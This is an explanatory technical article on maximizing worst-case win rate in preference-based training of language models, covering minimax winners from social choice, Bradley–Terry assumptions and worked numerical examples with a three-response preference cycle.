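# Maximizing worst-case win rate over a set of possible opponents

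## What is a worst-case win rate, and when does it differ from an ordinary win rate?

A language model's worst-case win rate is the share of head-to-head comparisons it wins against the opponent it beats least often in a given set. The idea belongs to preference learning, where developers train and score models on comparisons rather than on correct answers. A judge, either a person or another model, reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. Most readers can say which of two responses they prefer, even though nobody can write down the right answer to most open-ended requests.

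The usual score is the win rate against one fixed opponent, often the model that training started from. It takes little compute to measure and is easy to interpret, but it applies only to that opponent. A model can win 90% of its comparisons with one rival and 30% with another, and a developer who has measured only the first may wrongly expect the model to beat the second.

### The definitions

A preference function P(y ≻ y′) gives the probability that the judge prefers response y to response y′ on a given prompt. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) interprets it as the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers y. Because P(y ≻ y′) + P(y′ ≻ y) = 1, a response ties with itself at 1/2.

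A language model does not have one response to a prompt but a probability distribution over many, and the field calls that distribution a policy. To compare a policy π with an opponent ν, draw one response from each, ask the judge, and average over the draws:

P(π ≻ ν) = Σ π(y) ν(y′) P(y ≻ y′), summed over all pairs y, y′.

With many prompts, the win rate is the average of this number over the prompts.

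The opponent is often the reference policy, a fixed model that training keeps the new policy close to. *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (Cai, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes it as typically the model produced by supervised fine-tuning, before any training on preferences. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) treats a common case, in which a system samples N responses from a model and keeps the best. The score is then the probability that the kept response beats an ordinary response from the same model.

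Now replace the single opponent with an opponent set Q. The worst-case win rate of π is

min P(π ≻ ν) over all ν in Q,

and the objective is to choose π so that this minimum is as high as possible. The highest value that any allowed policy can reach is the guarantee. If Q has one member, nothing has changed and the objective is the ordinary win rate. If Q holds every possible policy, the solution is the minimax winner of social choice theory.

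### A cycle of three responses

In this example, one prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C. The judge prefers A to B with probability 0.9, B to C with probability 0.6, and C to A with probability 0.7. Each row below gives one response's win rate against each opponent.

| | against A | against B | against C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| C | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

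The columns show that C is the best reply to A, A is the best reply to B, and B is the best reply to C, so no single reply is best against every opponent. If the opponent plays each of the three equally often, A has the highest ordinary win rate (0.57, against 0.53 for C and 0.40 for B). If the opponent could be any of the three, C is the safer single choice because its worst case is 0.4, while A's is 0.3. A policy may also randomize. If only A and B are possible opponents, playing A half the time and C half the time wins 0.6 of games against A and 0.65 against B. Its worst case is therefore 0.6, compared with 0.5 for A alone and 0.4 for C alone.

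Cycles can arise even when every rater is consistent. Munos and colleagues give an example in which three raters each rank three responses in a strict order. Averaged over the raters, the first response beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first, each with probability 2/3. The cycle in the table is too strong to arise this way. Any strict ranking agrees with at most two of the three statements "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A", so the three probabilities can sum to at most 2 for a population of such raters, but those in the table sum to 2.2. Some of the judging must therefore be inconsistent from pair to pair, which is a fair assumption when the judge is a language model, as shown below.

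Trained models can also rank differently on the two scores. In a summarization experiment, Munos and colleagues trained thirteen models from one starting model and had a larger model, PaLM 2 Large, judge all fourteen against one another. The model with the highest win rate against the starting model (0.990) was trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard method, which fits a numerical reward to preference comparisons and then trains the model to raise it. MD1, which was trained against a blend of itself and the starting model, scored 0.982. When all fourteen models are the opponents, MD1 has the higher worst-case win rate. Its lowest result is 0.5, the tie with itself, while the RLHF model's is 0.402, against MD1.

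That is suggestive rather than conclusive, since the experimenters did not tune the methods and say that a fair comparison would need more work. Another model in the same table, trained only to beat the starting model, won just 0.148 of its comparisons with the RLHF model. At least part of this poor result came from learning its own task badly rather than from over-specialization, since it also had the lowest score of the thirteen against the starting model (0.943).

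### A list of opponents or an unknown mixture of them

Often a developer can name the likely opponents but not how often each will appear. This turns out not to matter for the worst case, because the win rate is linear in the opponent. If the opponent plays ν₁ with probability λ and ν₂ otherwise, then

P(π ≻ λν₁ + (1 − λ)ν₂) = λ P(π ≻ ν₁) + (1 − λ) P(π ≻ ν₂).

A policy's worst-case win rate over a list of opponents is the same as its worst-case win rate over all mixtures of them, because its win rate against a mixture is a weighted average of its win rates against each opponent, and a weighted average is never below its smallest term. In the example, C wins 0.7 against A and 0.4 against B, so against a mixture with share λ of A it wins 0.4 + 0.3λ. This is lowest at λ = 0, when the opponent is always B, so the worst case is 0.4 with or without mixtures. Measuring a policy against each opponent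 on the list is therefore enough to find its worst case over mixtures too.

In *Preference learning made easy*, Zhang and Ranganath (2025) include this linearity among the conditions an evaluation must meet to respect the comparison data. They also require linearity in the prompts and in the policy under test, and they require the score for a single pair of responses to rise with the probability of preference. They prove that the only evaluations that meet all the conditions are win rates, up to an increasing transformation of the preference probability.

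*Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals* (2026) compares each model with three anchor opponents (weak, medium and strong), running every comparison twice with the order of the answers swapped. The lowest of a model's three average scores would be its worst-case win rate over any mixture of the anchors. But the strong anchor is probably the hardest for nearly every model, in which case the minimum is just the ordinary win rate against that anchor. A longer list makes a difference only when different models have different hardest opponents.

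### One opponent for all prompts, or a new one for each

With more than one prompt, the minimum over opponents can be taken either after or before averaging over prompts. The pooled worst case is the lowest average win rate against any single opponent. The per-prompt worst case is the average of the win rates against the hardest opponent on each prompt, which can be a different opponent each time.

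Suppose two prompts are equally common, and each has responses A, B and C with the probabilities in the table. One rival model answers A to prompt 1 and B to prompt 2, and another answers B to prompt 1 and A to prompt 2. Against either rival, a policy that always answers C wins with probability 0.7 on one prompt and 0.4 on the other, so its pooled worst case is 0.55, above one half. If the rival is instead chosen separately for each prompt, C faces B on both prompts, and the per-prompt worst case is 0.4, below one half.

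The per-prompt number is never higher than the number that averages over prompts first. On each prompt, the policy's win rate against the hardest opponent is no higher than its win rate against any fixed opponent, and averaging over prompts preserves the inequality. The two numbers are equal when Q contains every way of combining responses across prompts, because some policy in Q then responds to each prompt as the hardest opponent for that prompt would. *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment* (2024) averages over prompts before taking the minimum and lets the opponent be any policy, so the two numbers are equal there. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) also averages first but restricts both the policy and its opponent to a given class, and the two numbers can differ if that class is narrow.

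It matters for finite lists of real models too. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) tested 20 models on the AlpacaEval benchmark, with language models as judges. For four selected triples of models, GPT-4-Turbo's preferences were non-transitive on 4% to 8% of the instructions, and the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo's were non-transitive on 21% to 23%. But when they averaged GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts over the instructions and over both orders of the answers, no three models formed a cycle.

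Some of those cycles were errors. With GPT-3.5-Turbo as judge, the order of the answers affected at least one comparison on over 96% of the instructions. A per-prompt worst case computed from such judgments would partly measure the judge's mistakes. The pooled version fits when the opponent is a single rival product, and the per-prompt version fits when users might take each question to whichever system handles it best.

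### When the opponent makes no difference

The choice of opponent ceases to matter for training if preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, which assigns each response one score r(y) and sets

P(y ≻ y′) = σ(r(y) − r(y′)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Since σ is increasing, a response with a higher score does better against every y′, and so against every mixture of them. Zhang and Ranganath prove the general result that, if scores are finite and the class of policies is rich enough to contain the optimum, the policies that maximize win rate are those that put all their probability on top-scoring responses, whoever the opponent is. Maximizing the worst-case win rate therefore gives the same policies as maximizing an ordinary win rate, although the win rate itself still depends on the opponent.

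Munos and colleagues give a small example that fits the Bradley–Terry model exactly. Responses U, V and W have scores 0, log 9 and log 2. V wins 0.90 of the time against U and 0.82 against W, and it has the highest win rate against every opponent. The A, B, C example cannot fit the model, because under Bradley–Terry the odds of A beating C must equal the odds of A beating B times the odds of B beating C. Win rates of 0.9 for A over B and 0.6 for B over C would therefore imply 0.93 for A over C, but the actual rate is 0.3.

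Even without a cycle, the best reply can depend on the opponent. If A's chance of beating C rose from 0.3 to 0.55, A would beat both of the others, but B would still be the best reply to C, with a 0.6 chance of winning. Preferences averaged over many people can also violate Bradley–Terry even if each person follows it. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) assumes that each user follows Bradley–Terry but lets scores vary freely between users, and averages over such users need not fit any single set of scores. Departures from Bradley–Terry can also be slight. In the data of Xu and colleagues, GPT-4-Turbo tied with GPT-4o, so Bradley–Terry predicts that both would have the same win rate against Claude-3-Opus, but GPT-4o won 0.68 and GPT-4-Turbo won 0.72.

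### Why a KL penalty brings the opponent back

In practice hardly anyone maximizes win rate alone. Training usually subtracts a penalty β·KL(π‖π_ref), where the KL divergence measures how far the policy π has moved from the reference policy π_ref and β sets the price of moving. Zhang and Ranganath derive the policy that is then optimal against an opponent ν:

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(P(y ≻ ν)/β).

The exponent depends on the opponent. Without the penalty, only the order of the responses affects which policy is optimal, and under Bradley–Terry that order is the same against every opponent. With the penalty, the sizes of the gaps between their win rates also matter, because any gain in win rate has to outweigh the penalty for moving further from the reference policy. These gaps vary with the opponent because σ is steep in the middle and flat at the ends. For example, with β = 0.2 and a reference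 policy that gives U, V and W a third each, the optimal policy puts 69% on V if the opponent plays U, and 77% if the opponent plays W.

A hard limit on the policy can have a more drastic effect. Munos and colleagues consider policies that must give U exactly twice the probability of V, as a stand-in for a strong penalty. The candidates to compare are then W alone and a mix of two-thirds U and one-third V. W has the higher win rate against U (0.67 to 0.63), but the mix has the higher win rate against V (0.23 to 0.18). The better policy therefore depends on the opponent, even though one set of scores explains every preference.

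In standard RLHF, the best policy doesn't depend on the opponent, because the objective is the average score r(y) rather than the win rate. Under Bradley–Terry, the log-odds of winning are r(y) − r(y′), and the policy can't change the opponent's term, r(y′). Zhang and Ranganath note that the opponent therefore drops out, with or without the KL penalty. If the objective is plain win rate, the best policy can still depend on the opponent.

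### Where the uncertainty comes from

When a benchmark changes its baseline, its ranking of models changes too. Xu and colleagues ranked 20 models by win rate against each of the 20 in turn, and only 20% of the models kept the same position in every ranking. On average, two of these rankings put 61% of the models in the same positions.

Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test in *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, using 22 models as anchors on the Arena-Hard-v2.0 benchmark. They measured agreement with human rankings by Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for reversed ones. Depending on the judge, tau differed by 0.18 to 0.31 between the best and worst anchors, at least as much as it did between the best and worst judges. Much of this instability comes from uninformative comparisons rather than true dependence on the opponent.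 The strongest anchor, OpenAI's o3, beat every other model on about 500 of the 750 prompts, and a prompt on which they all lose reveals little about which is better. A better-matched anchor would fix this problem without any worst-case objective.

Newer competitors are harder to plan for. Don-Yehiya and colleagues advise choosing a stronger anchor as the models under comparison improve. A benchmark can do this every few months, but a policy can't once it has finished training. Cai and colleagues point out that identity preference optimization (IPO), which trains a policy to beat a distribution fixed in advance, carries no guarantee against stronger policies that come later.

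The mix of opponents can change even when no new model appears, because a system that collects preferences also determines which responses people compare. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* contrasts two ways of choosing the pairs. Uniform sampling shows every pair equally often. Adaptive sampling draws one response from the current policy and the other at random from the rest, so with m responses the pair {a, b} appears with probability (π(a) + π(b))/(m − 1). In the example with A, B and C, uniform sampling compares C with A and B equally often, and C wins 0.55 of its comparisons. If the current policy gives A 80% probability and B and C 10% each, adaptive sampling compares C with A in 82% of C's comparisons. C's recorded win rate then rises to 0.65, although neither C nor anyone's preferences have changed.

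## What is the minimax winner in social choice?

Social choice theory studies how to turn many people's preferences into one decision. Two of its voting rules are called "minimax", and both try to make the worst result in pairwise comparisons as good as possible. The Simpson–Kramer rule picks a single option, while the other picks a probability distribution over options. In papers on language models, "minimax winner" means the distribution.

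### One response or a mixture

The Simpson–Kramer rule (Simpson, 1969; Kramer, 1973) scores each response by its lowest win rate against any other response and picks the response with the highest score. In the example with A, B and C, the lowest win rates are 0.3 for A, 0.1 for B and 0.4 for C, so the rule picks C.

The minimax winner is the policy with the highest worst-case win rate when every policy is a possible opponent. In the example, it plays A with probability 1/7, B with 2/7 and C with 4/7. Its worst-case win rate is 0.5, which is 0.1 higher than the best possible without randomizing.

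Social choice theorists call this distribution a maximal lottery. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited* (Brandl and Brandt, 2026) traces it to Kreweras, whose 1965 version depends only on which side has the majority, and to Fishburn, whose 1984 version also depends on the size of the majority. Several groups rediscovered Kreweras's version in the 1990s. In *Contextual Dueling Bandits*, Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues (2015) came to the idea from machine learning, where a system learns from duels between, for example, two rankings of search results, and named it the von Neumann winner.

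*A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Swamy, Dann and colleagues, 2024) uses the name "Minimax Winner" and defines it over randomized strategies. But it cites Simpson and Kramer for it alongside Kreweras and Fishburn, so a reader who follows the references can end up at the wrong rule. Other papers on language models avoid the name. For instance, *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) just describes the game in which one policy maximizes its win rate and the other minimizes it.

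### Solving the example by hand

A linear program finds the minimax winner. Write p_A, p_B and p_C for the three probabilities and v for the worst-case win rate. The program maximizes v subject to

- 0.5 p_A + 0.1 p_B + 0.7 p_C ≥ v (the opponent plays A)
- 0.9 p_A + 0.5 p_B + 0.4 p_C ≥ v (the opponent plays B)
- 0.3 p_A + 0.6 p_B + 0.5 p_C ≥ v (the opponent plays C)
- p_A + p_B + p_C = 1, with no probability negative.

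Three lines for the opponent are enough, because no mixture of A, B and C is harder to beat than the hardest of the three. No policy can push v above 0.5 either, since the opponent could copy the policy and win half the time. So set v = 0.5 and subtract 0.5(p_A + p_B + p_C), which equals 0.5, from both sides of each line. The three constraints become

p_C ≥ 2p_B, 4p_A ≥ p_C, and p_B ≥ 2p_A.

Together, they give p_C ≥ 2p_B ≥ 4p_A ≥ p_C. The chain begins and ends with the same number, so every inequality must be an equality. Therefore p_A, p_B and p_C are in the ratio 1 : 2 : 4, and no other policy reaches a worst-case win rate of 0.5. This policy's win rate is (0.5 + 0.2 + 2.8)/7 = 0.5 against A, (0.9 + 1.0 + 1.6)/7 = 0.5 against B, and (0.3 + 1.2 + 2.0)/7 = 0.5 against C.

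A has the highest win rate against an opponent that plays all three equally often, yet it gets the smallest share. In a cycle of three, each response's share is proportional to the winning margin between the other two. A beats B so heavily that any weight on B requires a lot of weight on C, which beats A, to offset B's losses.

The opponent may know these probabilities, but it must not see which response the policy draws. An opponent that saw the draw would answer A with C, B with A, and C with B, and the policy's win rate would fall to 0.3. Always playing C would then be safer, with a win rate of 0.4. The condition holds when two models answer the same prompt separately, but not when a rival reads the policy's answer and improves on it.

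### Why a minimax winner always exists

With single responses, it matters who chooses first. If the policy commits to one response and the opponent replies, the policy can secure only 0.4. If the opponent commits first, the policy can reply with a win rate of at least 0.6 (0.7 against A, 0.9 against B, 0.6 against C). Von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 says that this gap closes when the policy p and the opponent q may both randomize over a finite number of responses:

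max_p min_q P(p ≻ q) = min_q max_p P(p ≻ q).

Call the common value V. Since P(p ≻ q) = 1 − P(q ≻ p), the right-hand side equals

1 − max_q min_p P(q ≻ p).

The term after the minus sign is the left-hand side of the theorem with the two players' names swapped, so it also equals V. So V = 1 − V, which means V = 1/2. A policy that attains the maximum on the left wins at least half the time against every opponent.

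Dudík and colleagues give this argument for a game in which a win counts +1 and a loss −1, so the game's value is 0. *Distortion of Metric Voting with Bounded Randomness* (2026) states the result for vote shares, where the value is 1/2, and calls the game the Condorcet game.

The proof does not require preferences to be transitive, but it does require the policy and the opponent to choose from the same set. If their sets differ, the guarantee can move away from 1/2. The number of responses must also be finite, which a cap on their length ensures. Swamy and colleagues use a later theorem by Sion to cover more general classes of policies, provided they are convex and compact.

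There can be more than one minimax winner. If there are only two responses and they tie exactly, every mixture of them is a minimax winner. Such cases are rare, and *A Natural Adaptive Process for Collective Decision-Making* (2021) describes the set of preference tables that produce them as negligible. The minimax winner is always unique when an odd number of voters all have strict rankings, so adding one such voter settles any tie.

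### Clear winners and clear losers

If every response in some group S beats every response outside it, then every minimax winner puts all its probability on responses in S. To see why, let s be the minimax winner when only the responses in S are available. Then s wins at least half the time against each response in S and more than half the time against each response outside. If a policy put any probability outside S, s would beat it more than half the time, so that policy could not be a minimax winner.

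If S contains a single response, that response is a Condorcet winner, and the minimax winner assigns it probability 1. If S contains all responses but one, the excluded response loses to all the others, and the minimax winner assigns it probability 0.

The Simpson–Kramer rule also picks a Condorcet winner when there is one, because every other response then has a worst result below 1/2. But it can pick a response that loses to all the others. For example, 60 raters might disagree about A, B and C in a cycle, with 20 ranking them A, B, C, another 20 ranking them B, C, A, and the last 20 ranking them C, A, B. Nine raters in each group put a fourth, polarizing response D first, and the other eleven put it last.

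| | against A | against B | against C | against D | lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.55 | 0.33 |
| B | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.33 |
| C | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.33 |
| D | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.45 |

The Simpson–Kramer rule picks D, even though D loses every comparison and 55% of the raters rank it last, because the rule depends only on the size of each response's worst defeat and all of D's defeats are narrow. The minimax winner plays A, B and C a third of the time each and never plays D. Still, D is the correct choice for a developer who must commit to one response and cares only about the worst case.

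Condorcet winners are common when there are few options. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (Brandl, Brandt and Seedig, 2015) cites a review of 37 empirical studies which concluded that cycles probably aren't widespread, and simulations with 15 voters in which the chance of a Condorcet winner fell from 98% with three options to 59% with 50. Comparisons between whole language models resemble the case with few options. When Xu and colleagues averaged GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts over all instructions, no three models formed a cycle, so a minimax winner among those models would hardly need to mix.

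A prompt has far more possible responses. In *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025) concede that a single text is unlikely to beat every other text, so they use the Smith set, the smallest group whose members all beat everything outside it. By the argument above, the minimax winner is always in the Smith set. This guarantee is weaker when the set is large, since a long cycle that includes poor responses puts them in the set too.

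### Copies of a response

A language model can phrase one answer in hundreds of ways. The number of versions in a dataset is often an accident of sampling, but it affects average win rates. In the example, adding an exact copy of A to the pool lowers A's average from 0.57 to 0.55 and raises C's from 0.53 to 0.575, so C overtakes A although nobody's preferences have changed. Reward models have the same problem. In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain that a Bradley–Terry reward model with unlimited data and an unconstrained score for each response ranks responses by this kind of average, which voting theorists call the Borda score.

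The minimax winner still gives B 2/7 and C 4/7, and A's 1/7 can be divided between A and its copy in any way without changing any win rate. The copy adds a constraint that the linear program already contains.

The property extends to variants that the judge can tell apart, as long as they all do equally well against everything else. Suppose C is replaced by three variants in a cycle, where each beats the next with probability 0.9. All three have a worst result of 0.1, so the Simpson–Kramer rule switches from C to A, whose worst result is 0.3. The minimax winner splits C's probability of 4/7 equally among the three variants and leaves the probabilities of A and B unchanged.

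However, Halpern and colleagues warn that adding even an arbitrarily close copy of a policy can shift the minimax winner. Suppose A beats B with probability 0.501, so the minimax winner always plays A. Now add A′, which is nearly identical to A but beats A with probability 0.501 and loses to B with probability 0.501. The three form a cycle with equal margins, so the minimax winner plays each with probability 1/3, and B's share rises from 0 to 1/3. Always playing A still guarantees a win rate of at least 0.499. The near-copy therefore changes which policy is best but has little effect on A's worst-case win rate, and a training run that stops within 0.001 of the optimum could end at either A or the equal mixture.

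### Does the size of a majority count?

Kreweras's version of the rule ignores the size of each majority. In the example, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, so this version gives each a probability of one third. With the actual judge, that mixture wins only 43% of its comparisons with A, so it does not guarantee a win rate of at least one half.

Fishburn's version uses the margins P(y ≻ y′) − P(y′ ≻ y). Each margin equals 2P(y ≻ y′) − 1, so margins rescale every win rate in the same way and lead to the same policy as preference probabilities. A developer who replaces the raters' votes on each pair with a single majority label before training has switched to Kreweras's version, perhaps unintentionally. Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent deployments reduce preferences to majority labels.

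Using the probabilities also makes it safer to merge datasets. If the same policy is a minimax winner on two datasets, its win rate against any opponent on the merged data is a weighted average of its win rates on each, which are both at least 1/2. So it is a minimax winner on the merged data too. Swamy and colleagues point out that this matters for reusing preference data.

Majority labels lack this property. Suppose the first dataset is the example and a second one of the same size cycles in the opposite direction, in which B beats A with probability 0.6, C beats B with 0.7, and A beats C with 0.8. Kreweras's version gives each response probability 1/3 on both datasets. But on the merged data, A beats B with probability 0.65 and C with probability 0.55, so it chooses A alone.

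Brandl and Brandt prove that, among rules that meet a few mild conditions, only Fishburn's version passes both the test of merging and the test of variants. Many other rules pass one of them. Choosing a random voter's favorite passes only the test of merging. Cubing all the margins before solving the game passes only the test of variants, and in the example it would raise C's share from 57% to 88%.

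Maura-Rivero and colleagues prove that the minimax winner is still the solution when some raters have no preference between two responses, if each such case counts as half a win for each response. If these raters choose at random, the recorded choices already include the half wins on average. If they tend to choose whichever response comes first, the order of the responses has to be randomized.

### A training experiment with three colors

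Maura-Rivero and colleagues tested whether training can produce these policies. They asked Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google, to name its favorite color. They then invented populations of voters with fixed rankings of the colors and generated 2,048 comparisons for each population, drawing two colors and one voter at random for each comparison.

They trained one copy of the model with RLHF, the standard reward-based method, and another with Self-Play Preference Optimization (SPO), an algorithm from Swamy and colleagues. Under SPO, the model generates several answers to a prompt, and each answer's reward is the average rate at which voters prefer it to the others.

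| Population | Reward-based training | SPO |
|---|---|---|
| 2 voters: red, green, blue; 3 voters: blue, red, green | almost always red | almost always blue |
| the same voters, with green removed | almost always blue | almost always blue |
| 3 voters whose rankings form a cycle | always green | about a third each |

In the first population, blue is the Condorcet winner because it beats both red and green by three votes to two. Red has a higher average win rate because all five voters prefer it to green. It gets 7 of 10 possible votes against the other two colors, while blue gets 6. The reward-based model chose red because its objective is to maximize an average win rate. When the experimenters removed green, blue had the higher average, and the model switched to blue.

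Irrelevant alternatives can affect SPO. *Distortion in Online Voting* (2026) gives an example with three voters, two of whom prefer a first option to a second. The minimax winner never plays the second option until a third option arrives and completes a cycle, after which it plays the second option a third of the time. Maura-Rivero and colleagues conclude that SPO is unaffected by irrelevant alternatives, but their test shows this only for a population in which blue wins with or without green. A comparison between two given policies does, in general, depend only on the responses those two policies give.

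The experimenters also tuned the two methods differently. SPO ran for 30 epochs with batches of 128, while the reward-based training ran for 4 epochs with batches of 16 and a learning rate five times as high. SPO took its preferences directly from the proportions in the dataset, without a learned model. It also had a stronger bonus for varied output, and a tenth of each batch was drawn uniformly from the three colors.

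This makes the cycle result hard to interpret, because pressure toward variety leads to equal thirds whether or not the algorithm has found the minimax winner. A cycle with unequal margins, such as the one between A, B and C, would have distinguished the two explanations. The first population is better evidence because the same pressure worked against the outcome SPO reached. However, every answer was a single word, which is very different from open-ended text.

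### Should chance decide?

Many people object to leaving decisions to a random draw. Brandl and colleagues accept that a lottery for the US presidency would be highly controversial and that many would see it as a failure of deliberative democracy. They reply that the minimax winner is a lottery only when there is no Condorcet winner, that is, when every option loses to or ties with some other. These lotteries also tend to include few options, fewer than four on average in simulations with up to 30.

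Their other reply is that a voter who gets only one draw may reasonably prefer a certain outcome, but when a group draws a place for lunch every day, each place will be chosen about as often as its probability implies. Brandl and colleagues give internet radio as another example of repeated choice, and they note that the probabilities can also stand for shares of time or money, with no lottery.

Language models seem to fit this second reply well. Maura-Rivero and colleagues already treat a model as a distribution over responses, so adopting a minimax winner only changes the probabilities. They compare a model that has only been pretrained to a lottery in which the people who wrote the training text hold the tickets, with more tickets for those who wrote more. Since a deployed model may receive the same question from thousands of people, each response's share across users does come close to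 its probability.

They don't even out for a person who asks once. Few users would mind if the wording varied between conversations, but a cycle can also involve answers that disagree in substance, so two people with the same question can get conflicting advice. Randomizing also doesn't help a minority when a Condorcet winner exists, because the model then gives that response every time. A developer can make the model consistent by having it always give its most probable response, but in the example that response is C, and the guarantee drops from 0.5 back to 0.4.

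## How large a win rate can be guaranteed?

For a list of opponents Q, write V(Q) for the guarantee, the highest worst-case win rate that any policy can reach:

V(Q) = max_π min_{ν ∈ Q} P(π ≻ ν).

The policy π can mix all the available responses in any proportions, and Q is finite. A developer who knows the preference function can compute V(Q) using the same kind of linear program that finds the minimax winner, with one constraint for each opponent in Q.

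### Three facts about the guarantee

Adding an opponent to the set never raises the win rate that can be guaranteed. A policy's worst-case win rate is its minimum over the set, and adding an opponent can only lower that minimum or leave it unchanged. Since this is true of every policy, the highest worst-case win rate can't rise either.

The guaranteed win rate is also at least 1/2. A minimax winner always exists, by von Neumann's theorem, and it wins at least half the time against every opponent, including those outside the set.

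Finally, V(Q) equals 1/2 exactly when some mixture of the opponents in Q is itself a minimax winner. Suppose ν* is such a mixture. No policy wins more than half the time against ν*, so at least one opponent in the mixture must hold it to 1/2 or less. That proves one direction. For the other, apply the minimax theorem to the game in which the opponent may only mix members of Q:

V(Q) = min_ν max_π P(π ≻ ν), where ν ranges over mixtures of Q.

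If V(Q) = 1/2, no policy wins more than half the time against the mixture ν* that attains the minimum on the right. So ν* wins at least half the time against every policy, which makes it a minimax winner.

The last equation also shows that the guarantee V(Q) is the win rate of the best reply to the hardest-to-beat mixture of the listed opponents. A guarantee far above 1/2 therefore means that the list is weak, however long it is. A single opponent brings the guarantee down to 1/2 if it is a minimax winner. If a thousand opponents share a flaw that lets one response beat each of them 95% of the time, the guarantee is still at least 0.95.

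### The example, set by set

In the running example, A beats B with probability 0.9, B beats C with 0.6, and C beats A with 0.7. These are the guarantees for every possible set of opponents.

| Opponent set | Guarantee | Best policy |
|---|---|---|
| {B} | 0.9 | A |
| {A} | 0.7 | C |
| {C} | 0.6 | B |
| {A, B} | 43/70 ≈ 0.614 | 3/7 A, 4/7 C |
| {B, C} | 39/70 ≈ 0.557 | 1/7 A, 6/7 B |
| {A, C} | 37/70 ≈ 0.529 | 2/7 B, 5/7 C |
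| {A, B, C} | 0.5 | 1/7 A, 2/7 B, 4/7 C |

The entry for {A, B} comes from a policy that plays A with probability p and C otherwise. It wins 0.7 − 0.2p against A and 0.4 + 0.5p against B, and both equal 43/70 at p = 3/7. No policy can guarantee more, because against an opponent that plays A with probability 5/7 and B with probability 2/7, A and C each win 43/70 and B wins only 0.214.

C is the hardest single response to beat, since the best reply to it wins only 0.6 of the time. Leaving C off the list raises the guarantee from 0.5 to 0.614, more than leaving off A or B does. A developer can therefore get a more impressive guarantee by omitting the strongest opponent.

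A guarantee covers only the listed opponents and their mixtures. The best policy for {A, B} wins only (0.9 + 2.0)/7 ≈ 0.414 of its comparisons with C. The best policy for {B, C} wins only 0.157 of its comparisons with A, because it plays B six times out of seven and A reliably beats B. Leaving A off the list lowers the worst-case win rate the most here, even though the minimax winner plays A less than any other response.

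With several prompts, the guarantee also depends on whether a developer pools them. In the earlier case of two equally common prompts, one rival answers A to prompt 1 and B to prompt 2, and the other does the reverse. Always answering A ties on one prompt and wins 0.9 on the other, so it averages 0.7 against either rival. If the opponent picks a rival by a coin toss, it plays A and B equally often on both prompts, and no policy wins more than 0.7 against that mixture. The pooled guarantee is therefore 0.7. If the opponent may choose a rival separately on each prompt, the guarantee is 0.614, as in the table. A pooled guarantee falls to 1/2 only if one mixture of the rivals is a minimax winner on every prompt, which is hard to satisfy with a short list of real models.

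### When the floor of one half fails

The floor depends on the policy being able to produce the right responses. Suppose a model can produce only A and B, perhaps because it is small or because training kept it close to a starting model that never wrote C. If it plays A with probability p, its win rate is 0.1 + 0.4p against A, 0.5 + 0.4p against B and 0.6 − 0.3p against C. The lowest of these three win rates is highest at p = 5/7, where the model wins 27/70 of the time, or about 0.386, against both A and C.

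The guaranteed win rate of 27/70 equals 1 − 43/70 because the model limited to A and B now has the opponent's role from the previous calculation, and it plays the same mixture of 5/7 and 2/7. Whenever two sides choose from different sets of policies, the win rates they can guarantee add up to 1.

A policy can guarantee a win rate of at least 1/2 against every opponent in Q if it can copy any mixture of those opponents, even if it can't produce every possible response. It does this by playing a minimax winner of the smaller game in which both players choose only from Q. Access to further responses can't lower this guarantee and may raise it.

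### Committing to a single response

A developer who wants every user to get the same answer can't mix responses, and the worst case can be very low. Suppose m equal-sized groups of raters rank m responses. The first group's order is y₁, y₂, …, y_m, and each further group takes the previous group's order and moves the top response to the bottom. Then all but one of the groups rank y₁ above y₂, all but one rank y₂ above y₃, and so on, and all but one rank y_m above y₁. Every response therefore loses to some other response in m − 1 of the m groups, so its worst-case win rate is 1/m, or 0.01 with a hundred groups. A policy that plays all m responses with equal probability still wins exactly half the time against each of them.

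If each rater ranks the T responses consistently, some response always has a worst-case win rate of at least 1/T, leaving ties aside. This follows from *Consistent Majority Rules over Compact Sets of Alternatives* (Greenberg, 1979), which shows that with T options, some option is sure to survive every challenge exactly when change requires a majority larger than (T − 1)/T.

To see why, suppose that every response had a challenger that more than (T − 1)/T of the raters preferred. If we keep moving from each response to its challenger, we must eventually return to one we have already visited, because there are only T responses. This forms a loop of at most T steps. Fewer than 1/T of the raters disagree with any given step, so at least one rater agrees with every step, which is impossible if that rater's ranking is consistent. The argument doesn't apply to a judge with inconsistent preferences.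 If a language model always prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, each response on its own has a worst-case win rate of 0.

A large T need not make the guarantee useless for text. The number of possible responses is astronomical, but most of them are bad and nearly all raters agree about that. *Measuring Majority Power and Veto Power of Voting Rules* (2018) finds the same fraction for the Simpson–Kramer rule, which picks the response with the highest worst-case win rate. If more than (k − 1)/k of the raters rank the same k responses (two or more) above everything else, in any order, the rule always picks one of the k. That response has a worst-case win rate of at least 1/k, however many bad responses exist. For example, if 70% of raters agree on the top three, one of those three wins at least a third of the time against every other response.

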